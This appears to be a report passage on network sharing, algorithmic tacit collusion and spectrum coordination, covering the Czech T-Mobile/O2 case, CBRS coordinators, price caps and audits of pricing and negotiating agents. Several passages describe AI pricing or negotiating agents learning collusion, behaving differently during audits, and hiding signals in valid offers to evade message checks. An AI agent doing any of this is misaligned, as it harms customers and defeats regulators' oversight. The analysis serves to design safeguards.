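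The leading EU case on network sharing comes from Czechia, where the two largest mobile operators, T-Mobile and O2, served about three quarters of subscribers. They shared their networks everywhere except in Prague and Brno. T-Mobile ran the shared equipment in one part of the country, and CETIN, the company that had taken over O2's network, ran it in the other. Each operator therefore depended on its competitor, or its competitor's supplier, to improve its service in half of the shared area. The European Commission feared that this would discourage both from investing. Margrethe Vestager, then competition commissioner, acknowledged that sharing brings faster roll-out, lower costs and better rural coverage, but said in the Commission's *Antitrust* announcement that these agreements "did not strike the right balance".

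The companies offered changes, which the European Commission made binding in July 2022 (*Case AT.40305*, 2022). They agreed to modernise equipment so that each could deploy some frequencies on its own, and to charge each other cost-based prices for these separate deployments. They also promised to exchange only the information strictly necessary for the shared network, as the Commission had set out when it published the proposals. Because CETIN dealt with both sides, it had to take measures to prevent information from passing between them, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission accepts commitments from T-Mobile CZ, CETIN and O2 CZ*.

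T-Mobile Czech Republic's *The European Commission terminates the administrative proceedings regarding the mobile network sharing* presents the outcome as a victory, stressing that the commitments were voluntary and that the Commission rejected a complaint from Vodafone. The companies did offer the commitments voluntarily, but they can be fined for breaking them. The Commission closed the case without deciding whether anyone had broken the law, so the case is a guide to acceptable safeguards but not a precedent on which exchanges are illegal. Under a similar standard in the 2023 guidelines, operators that share a network should keep control of their own core networks, make independent retail and wholesale decisions, remain free to deploy separately and exchange no more information than the sharing requires.

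"Strictly necessary" is easier to apply to some data than to others:

| Data | Technical use | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Faults and maintenance times | Keep a link or mast working | Little about commercial plans |
| Current load on shared equipment | Divide capacity from moment to moment | Where the partner has customers or idle capacity |
| Traffic forecasts for each area | Decide on upgrades | Where it expects to win customers |
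| Dates for new services on shared masts | Prepare the equipment | When and where it will compete harder |
| Retail prices, discounts and customer names | None | Its commercial strategy |

Operators should not exchange the retail data in the last row. The rows in between are harder to judge, because the same figures that help two operators avoid interference would also let each check whether the other is holding back capacity to raise the price. A necessity test can limit how much of this data they exchange, but they could still use what they share for that purpose.

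The usual safeguards when competitors share data are to delay it until it is old or to combine it so that no single firm can be identified. RealPage's settlement uses both. These safeguards suit quarterly reports that people read, but an agent that divides radio capacity needs the current load at a particular mast. Operators would have to rely more on separating uses, so that the agent that manages the network cannot pass its data to the agent that sets prices. A single language-model agent that did both jobs with one memory would defeat that separation.

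### Whether to widen the prohibition

Lawyers were arguing about tacit collusion long before software set prices. Donald Turner, a Harvard professor who later headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote in 1962 that courts should not punish firms for taking account of their rivals, partly because no sensible court order could make them stop. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that the Sherman Act could cover tacit collusion, since each firm in effect accepts the others' offer to keep prices high. As a judge, he wrote the 2015 ruling in favour of the mobile carriers. In 2013, Louis Kaplow of Harvard revived the case for a wider rule, arguing that courts should look at whether firms coordinate successfully, because customers lose as much whether or not the firms spoke.

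Software has strengthened this argument. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee warned that algorithmic price fixing works on a larger scale than traditional price fixing and is harder to detect and prove. The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its Las Vegas ruling (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*). Joshua Davis, a lawyer who represented the institute in the Atlantic City case, feared that the ruling might unintentionally enable anticompetitive conduct, according to Berger Montague's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Bolsters Legality of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). These critics mainly want courts to treat shared software more strictly, and their proposals would not apply to two operators with separate agents.

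The economist Joseph Harrington suggested in 2018 that the law could ban pricing algorithms that reward a rival for high prices and punish it for low ones. Such a ban is possible because an agent's strategy is written in code or can be tested, and it would not require proof of a meeting of minds between the firms. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the prices agents learn to set can stay high even when punishment does little to deter price cuts, and Harrington's rule could miss such agents. A rule against high prices as such would catch them, but it would also catch an operator whose price is high because its network is full.

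Opponents of a wider ban worry that it would cover ordinary business tools. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels in the Atlantic City case, asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same formulas in Excel. The Third Circuit took the warning seriously but answered that a spreadsheet does not collect rivals' secrets and use them to advise everyone. It borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the FTC, who said that if "a guy named Bob" may not do something, an algorithm probably may not either. The Ninth Circuit worried that a broad rule would force a firm to choose an inferior supplier because its rival had already hired the best one.

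*AI agents*, an opinion that France's Autorité de la concurrence published in July 2026, recommends applying existing law fully and trying non-binding guidance before new rules. It says any new rules should come from the EU. Firms and institutions that the authority consulted saw a risk of collusion if agents came to take part in price negotiations, but most favoured a stable legal framework. The opinion considers agents that shop for consumers, not agents that negotiate for networks, so it does not settle whether operators' agents need new rules.

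Turner's objection about remedies is now weaker. A court could hardly order managers to forget what they know about a rival, but it can order a company to remove an input from its software or retrain a model, as the RealPage settlement does. It is still hard to know which change would restore competition. Removing a rival's confidential data would not change how an agent behaves if it learned from public prices. Removing public prices as well could leave the agent unable to respond when the rival made customers a better offer.

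## Rules that change what the agents do

Competition law can punish rivals that agree on prices, but probably not two agents that learn separately to keep prices high. Regulators and operators can also change the conditions in which agents act, for instance who assigns the channels, which prices are allowed or what the software may see. These remedies address different problems, and the evidence for them varies widely:

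| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinator that assigns channels | Interference | Live networks |
| Listening before transmitting | Interference | Live networks |
| Price caps | High prices | Live markets |
| Unequal shares of spectrum | Collusion | Theory |
| Less memory or less data about rivals | High prices that depend on retaliation | Simulation |
| Audits of pricing software | High prices that agents learn | Simulation and theory |
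| Checks on agents' messages | Breaches of negotiation rules | Small laboratory trials |

### A coordinator for the US 3.5 GHz band

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) is a shared American band of 150 MHz, divided into fifteen channels. Navy radars and some other older users have first priority. Firms that bought county licences, which cover up to seven channels, come next. Anyone with approved equipment may use the remaining capacity without a licence fee. In July 2026, 96.3% of the radios used this free tier, as Neenan (2026) reports in *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says*. The band had more than 440,000 radios in May 2026, according to Keller and Heckman's *Communications and Technology Alert*, a law firm's newsletter.

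A radio in this band must request a channel from a Spectrum Access System, an automated coordinator that a company runs with FCC approval. The radio registers its location and antenna, and the coordinator calculates whether the total interference to radars and licence holders would stay within the limits. After receiving a channel, the radio checks in regularly, and the coordinator can order it to reduce power or stop. When coastal sensors detect a radar, the coordinator has five minutes to clear the channel, as Purbasha, Alom and colleagues (2026) explain in *zkSAS*. It first suspends the radios that cause the most interference.

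Google, Federated Wireless and other companies run competing coordinators. Each manages only its own customers' radios, so they synchronise every 24 hours. WinnForum's *Coordinated Periodic Activities Policy* (2018) sets out the procedure:

1. At an agreed time, each coordinator makes a record of its active radios and grants, the areas it must protect and the sensors.
2. Each downloads the others' records and updates its official data.
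3. Each identifies grants that have to end, for example because a radio holds grants from two coordinators at once.
4. Each separately calculates how much power every remaining radio may use, and which radios must stop if a radar appears.
5. By a common deadline, each applies the results to its own customers. It may issue new grants five minutes later.

All coordinators must allocate power in a substantially similar way, so none can attract customers by letting them cause more interference than a competitor would allow.

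The system is slow compared with the contest radios, which adjusted within seconds. Celona, a supplier of private networks, tells customers that new radios near protected coasts wait 24 hours for the interference calculations, and that a suspension for radar lasts about two hours on average. Since 2024, coordinators may let some radios check in once a day instead of every five minutes. Hill (2023) reported that the US government supported this change where a clash with older users was unlikely, because it would make the service more stable. The delay also protects against rapid oscillation, because a radio that needs permission to change channels can't keep switching in response to its rivals. *From Open RAN to Open Spectrum* (2026) proposes a coordinator that would start resolving conflicts within tens to hundreds of milliseconds, but it is only a design.

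### Most rivals in the band have no protection from each other

The coordinator protects radars from all other users, and licence holders from free-tier users. It does not protect free-tier users from each other, although they operate nearly all the radios.

Tusha, Tusha and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Secondary Coexistence in a Real-World CBRS Deployment*, measured the consequences in South Bend, Indiana, where the school district runs a network for students' families. Google's coordinator listed every channel as available, but some worked badly. One of the district's cells used the top of the band, next to frequencies that Verizon licenses for 5G. When the researchers had the cell moved to the bottom of the band, its median speed rose from 9 to 21 megabits per second. They also moved a cell that was receiving interference from another cell in the district's network.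 Its peak speed rose from 100 to 120 megabits per second, but its median did not change.

Neither case measures interference between two rivals on the same free channel. But Verizon was also using CBRS channels across almost the whole band in the area, and combined up to five 20 MHz channels. Tusha and colleagues expect this to slow smaller networks. They also found that changing a channel "took a while" because the coordinator had to authorise it.

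The OnGo Alliance, an industry group, has designed a remedy for such conflicts. Under its *Best Practices for Collaborative GAA Coexistence* (2024), an operator that suffers interference can ask its coordinator for a common frequency plan. The plan gives each radio primary channels that it shares with no nearby radio that might interfere. The radio may also use secondary channels if it does not disturb anyone's primary channel. Coordinators then refuse any request that breaks the plan. But every operator involved must first approve the plan, so one that already occupies most of the band can block it. Under the guide, operators should take only the channels they need, but those that take more face no penalty.

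Central control also creates a common point of failure. If the coastal sensors fail, the coordinator must assume that a radar is present and may have to shut down radios. In September 2026, before a hurricane reached Hawaii, the FCC's *Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026) suspended this rule for sensors that lost power or their connection. Without the waiver, about 500 radios serving thousands of customers could have stopped. The order cites 18 similar waivers since 2022.

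The band's future is also uncertain. A July 2025 law requires the government to auction 800 MHz of spectrum and does not exempt CBRS. The FCC has separately asked whether to allow higher power, as carriers want. Andy Clegg, who helped design the system, says in Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026) that its coordinators "have no way of dealing with" interference from neighbouring channels. Clegg's firm has worked for opponents of higher power, but the South Bend measurements support his technical point. In October 2026, the band's supporters still feared both an auction and higher power.

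### Listening before transmitting

Wi-Fi manages interference without a coordinator. Under listen-before-talk, a radio transmits only after the channel has been quiet for a short time plus a random number of 9-microsecond slots. If another radio starts first, the waiting radio pauses its countdown and resumes when the channel is free.

For example, two networks waiting to transmit might each draw a random number from 0 to 15. The network with the lower number goes first, and they collide only if the numbers match, which happens one time in 16. After a collision, both draw from a range twice as large. Randomness separates the timing of agents that would otherwise keep acting at the same moment, as it did for the route controllers that switched links at random.

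The rule adds some waiting time, and it fails when a transmitter can't detect the one it interferes with. For example, a receiver halfway between two distant transmitters may get both signals at once. Wi-Fi also waits for other Wi-Fi signals that are about a hundredth as strong as the weakest foreign signal it waits for, so a mobile network's signal can be strong enough to interfere with Wi-Fi but too weak to make it wait.

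An operator can gain an advantage by drawing its waiting time from a lower range or by transmitting for longer. If one network draws from 0 to 3 while its rival draws from 0 to 15, it goes first 84% of the time when both draw afresh, and the rival goes first 9% of the time. If two networks take equal turns but one transmits for 8 milliseconds and the other for 2, the first gets 80% of the airtime. A regulator therefore has to limit the waiting range and the length of transmissions as well as require listening. It can test equipment for compliance with these rules before sale.

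Mobile operators began planning to use Wi-Fi's 5 GHz band around 2013. In *LTE in Unlicensed Spectrum*, Guo, Teng and Honig (2014) list listen-before-talk among the proposals for sharing the band. The industry was divided. Nokia thought simple methods would allow fair sharing, while an Israeli industry association argued that detecting each other's energy would serve both systems badly. Guo and colleagues recommended that the mobile standard include a way to punish networks that break the sharing rules.

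Two versions of the technology followed. LTE-U, for countries such as the United States that did not require listening, switched on and off in a cycle that adapted to nearby Wi-Fi. Licensed Assisted Access (LAA) listened before each transmission, as European rules required. Test results for LTE-U differed according to the testers' commercial interests. Qualcomm, which had developed it, reported that it affected Wi-Fi no more than another Wi-Fi network would, while Google and the cable industry's laboratory found that it could slow Wi-Fi badly. Sathya, Rochman and Ghosh measured live LAA networks in Chicago and concluded in 2021 that, even with listening, sharing remained difficult in dense areas where both systems combined several channels.

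### Caps on prices and unequal shares of spectrum

Neither a coordinator nor a courtesy rule stops operators from overcharging for the capacity they share. The organisers of the DARPA contest could protect weak networks by changing the scoring, and a regulator can similarly change which behaviour is profitable.

*Operator Collusion and Market Regulation Policies for Wireless Spectrum Management* (Korcak, Iosifidis and colleagues, 2016) analyses collusion with two connected games. In one, customers gradually move between operators without knowing exactly how good each service is. In the other, operators can form coalitions that act as one seller, and the paper works out when a monopoly or a smaller cartel is stable. It proposes a direct remedy, capping prices, and an indirect one, giving operators different amounts of spectrum. *Collusion of operators in wireless spectrum markets* (2012),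 which uses a similar model, describes the aim as changing operators' motives instead of relying on law enforcement. Such remedies would not require proof of an agreement, so they could also work against agents that never communicate.

To see how a price cap works, suppose that operators A and B each have 50 units of capacity, may leave any amount idle, and again face a price of 4 − 0.03 × total traffic. One-shot Cournot competition leads to a price of 1.33, and a cartel would charge 2. If a regulator caps the price at 1.33, the operators gain nothing by carrying less traffic, because doing so no longer raises the price. A cap of 1.80 would still let them raise the price by cutting traffic from 89 units to 73.

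To set a price cap, the regulator needs to know roughly what the competitive price is, and it has to update the cap as costs and demand change. Operators could respond to the cap by letting service quality fall. Caps can still lower prices in real markets, as BEREC found for European roaming, although operators there may now agree to set the wholesale caps aside.

Unequal spectrum makes collusion harder to sustain, but it raises the price customers pay when operators don't collude. If A has 70 units of capacity and B has 30, the discount factor they need to sustain the cartel price rises from 0.53 to about 0.60, because it is harder to find a division that satisfies both. A is also large enough to gain by holding back traffic on its own, which raises the one-shot price from 1.33 to 1.55. A regulator would have to weigh this certain price increase against a modest reduction in the risk of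 collusion. Korcak and colleagues' model is theoretical, and its operators form coalitions instead of learning their strategies.

### Limiting what pricing agents remember and see

In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, agents without memory set prices close to the competitive level, but in a similar test, removing memory did not consistently lower generators' bids. Limiting memory can therefore prevent retaliation without removing high prices that have another cause. Nobody appears to have tested memory limits on operators' live pricing systems.

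The limit is also easy to get around. In the earlier example, firm A sells 10 − 2a + b units when it charges a and its rival charges b, so A can calculate the hidden price from its own sales. If A charges 5 and its sales fall from 5 units to 4, the rival must have cut its price from 5 to 4. Real demand is noisier, but a large price cut would still show. An operator could also let its agent write notes to itself, or have staff adjust the agent's settings after watching the rival.

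A forgetful agent also loses useful abilities. It cannot match a rival's better offer if it is not allowed to see it, and it cannot enforce a division of a radio band. This kind of rule should therefore apply to software that sets prices but not to software that manages interference.

### Auditing the software

An auditor can test for retaliation by forcing one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did. The auditor should also force a price rise, because a rival that lowers its price in both cases may not be retaliating.

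Such an audit needs the software of both firms, because an agent that keeps prices high with its actual rival might look competitive against a simulated one. An operator could also design its software to behave differently during an audit. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years by detecting emissions tests and reducing pollution only during them.

Another kind of audit measures regret, which is the profit a firm gave up by not choosing its best alternative:

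regret = best profit available against the rival's actual prices − profit earned

In the example with sales of 10 − 2a + b, suppose both firms charge the cartel price of 5 and have no costs. Each sells 5 units and earns 25. The best price against a rival charging 5 is 3.75, which would bring sales of 7.5 units and a profit of 28.1. The regret is therefore 3.1 per round, and it would be zero if both charged the one-shot price of 3.33. The audit does not need to establish why a firm didn't cut its price, so it can catch agents that fear retaliation as well as agents that stopped learning too early. It would also clear an operator whose price is high because its network is full, since a lower price would not let it sell any more.

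Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed an audit based on regret in 2024, and later pointed out that a firm could pass by overstating its costs. In the example, a firm that claims a cost of 2.50 per unit makes 5 look like its best price. The auditor also needs good evidence of what the firm would have sold at prices it rarely charged, so the firm may have to experiment with its prices.

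Some harmful prices would pass a regret test because the agent could not have earned more by charging a different price. For example, a high termination charge can make the monopoly price each network's best reply to the other, so both networks would pass. A generator behind a full power line would pass for the same reason. Auditors have mainly used simulations to test how agents respond to forced price deviations, and no telecoms regulator appears to use either test on operators' agents.

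### Checking negotiations as they happen

For agents that bargain, software can check each message before it reaches the other side. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built such a check for A2A, a standard for messages between agents of different organisations. It blocks an offer sent out of turn or after the deadline. In an auction, it hides each bid from the other bidders until bidding closes. Each bidder must also send a coded fingerprint of its bid in advance, so it can't change the amount later. The check flags but doesn't block suspicious moves that are legal, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the last one.

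Albayaydh and Zhao tested two small Llama models in 30 trials per model and condition. Two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. Giving each agent all of its preferred good creates the most joint value, and splitting both goods evenly creates 75% of that maximum.

| | Smaller model: share of highest joint value | Spread between trials | Larger model: share of highest joint value | Spread between trials |
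|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75% | 10 points | 76% | 9 points |
| Fixed message format | 76% | 15 points | 84% | 7 points |
| Fixed format with checks | 78% | 8 points | 83% | 6 points |

The figures cover negotiations that ended in agreement, which were over 90% of those held in free conversation and all of those with a fixed format. The checks made results more consistent but hardly changed the average, and the agents still did only slightly better than an even split.

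In a second-price auction, the bidder with the highest value won every time with both models. The larger model bid its true value of 90 in all 30 trials, whereas the smaller one did so only once and otherwise bid from 75 to 100. Checking only who won would not have revealed this difference. An operator that replaces its model should therefore retest its agent's bidding, even if the rules stay the same.

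None of these checks tests for collusion. Two operators' agents could exchange correctly formatted offers in the right order and still agree on a termination charge that harms customers. They could also hide a message in a valid number, as bidders did in the American licence auctions. For example, an offer of 0.378 of a good is valid, but its digits could also refer to market 378. A checker could prevent this by rounding offers, but the deals would be less exact. The arbiter in Agoran does compare messages with known patterns of collusion, but agents might invent a new pattern or communicate outside the checked channel.

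### When data for sharing also supports high prices

The observations that let operators enforce a division of a band, as in Guo and colleagues' scheme, also show whether a rival is still holding back capacity to keep prices high. Delaying the data makes both arrangements harder to sustain, especially the withholding. If A and B learn of a breach only after k months, restraint lasts only if δᵏ, instead of the monthly discount factor δ, is at least the critical discount factor. That factor was 3/7 for dividing the band and 2/3 for leaving capacity idle. If δ is 0.9, the operators can sustain the division with a delay of up to eight months but the high price with a delay of only up to three. In this example, publishing the data four to eight months late would therefore stop the withholding and preserve the sharing.

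Operators do not depend on published data. An operator's own receivers detect interference immediately, which helps sharing, but the operator can also measure how much of the band a rival uses. Tusha and colleagues mapped Verizon's channels in South Bend with ordinary phones and a handheld scanner. A rule that forbids rivals to exchange data on spectrum use would not stop their agents from collecting it.

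A coordinator can keep rivals from seeing some of the more revealing information. The CBRS coordinators exchange detailed records of radios with each other, but FCC confidentiality rules limit what they may tell operators. The protection is weaker when operators try to resolve a conflict. The report forms in OnGo Alliance's guide ask for a network's coverage area, the number of user devices and the bandwidth it needs. If the sender approves, the coordinator may pass the report to the interfering operator. A rival's pricing agent could learn from it where the network was short of capacity and so could not take many customers if the rival raised its prices.

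Cryptography may let operators check that the rules are followed while disclosing less. Purbasha and colleagues built a prototype in which the coordinator publishes a fingerprint of the whole channel allocation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An operator can confirm that the allocation respects the interference limits and includes its own assignment, without seeing its rivals' assignments. Producing the proof takes longer as the number of users grows, while checking it stays quick.

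The proof covers only the coordinator's calculation. An operator could still cause interference under a valid proof by giving false locations for its radios or transmitting outside its grant. Detecting this would require measuring the signals, and if the rivals do this themselves, they again see how much capacity each of them is using.
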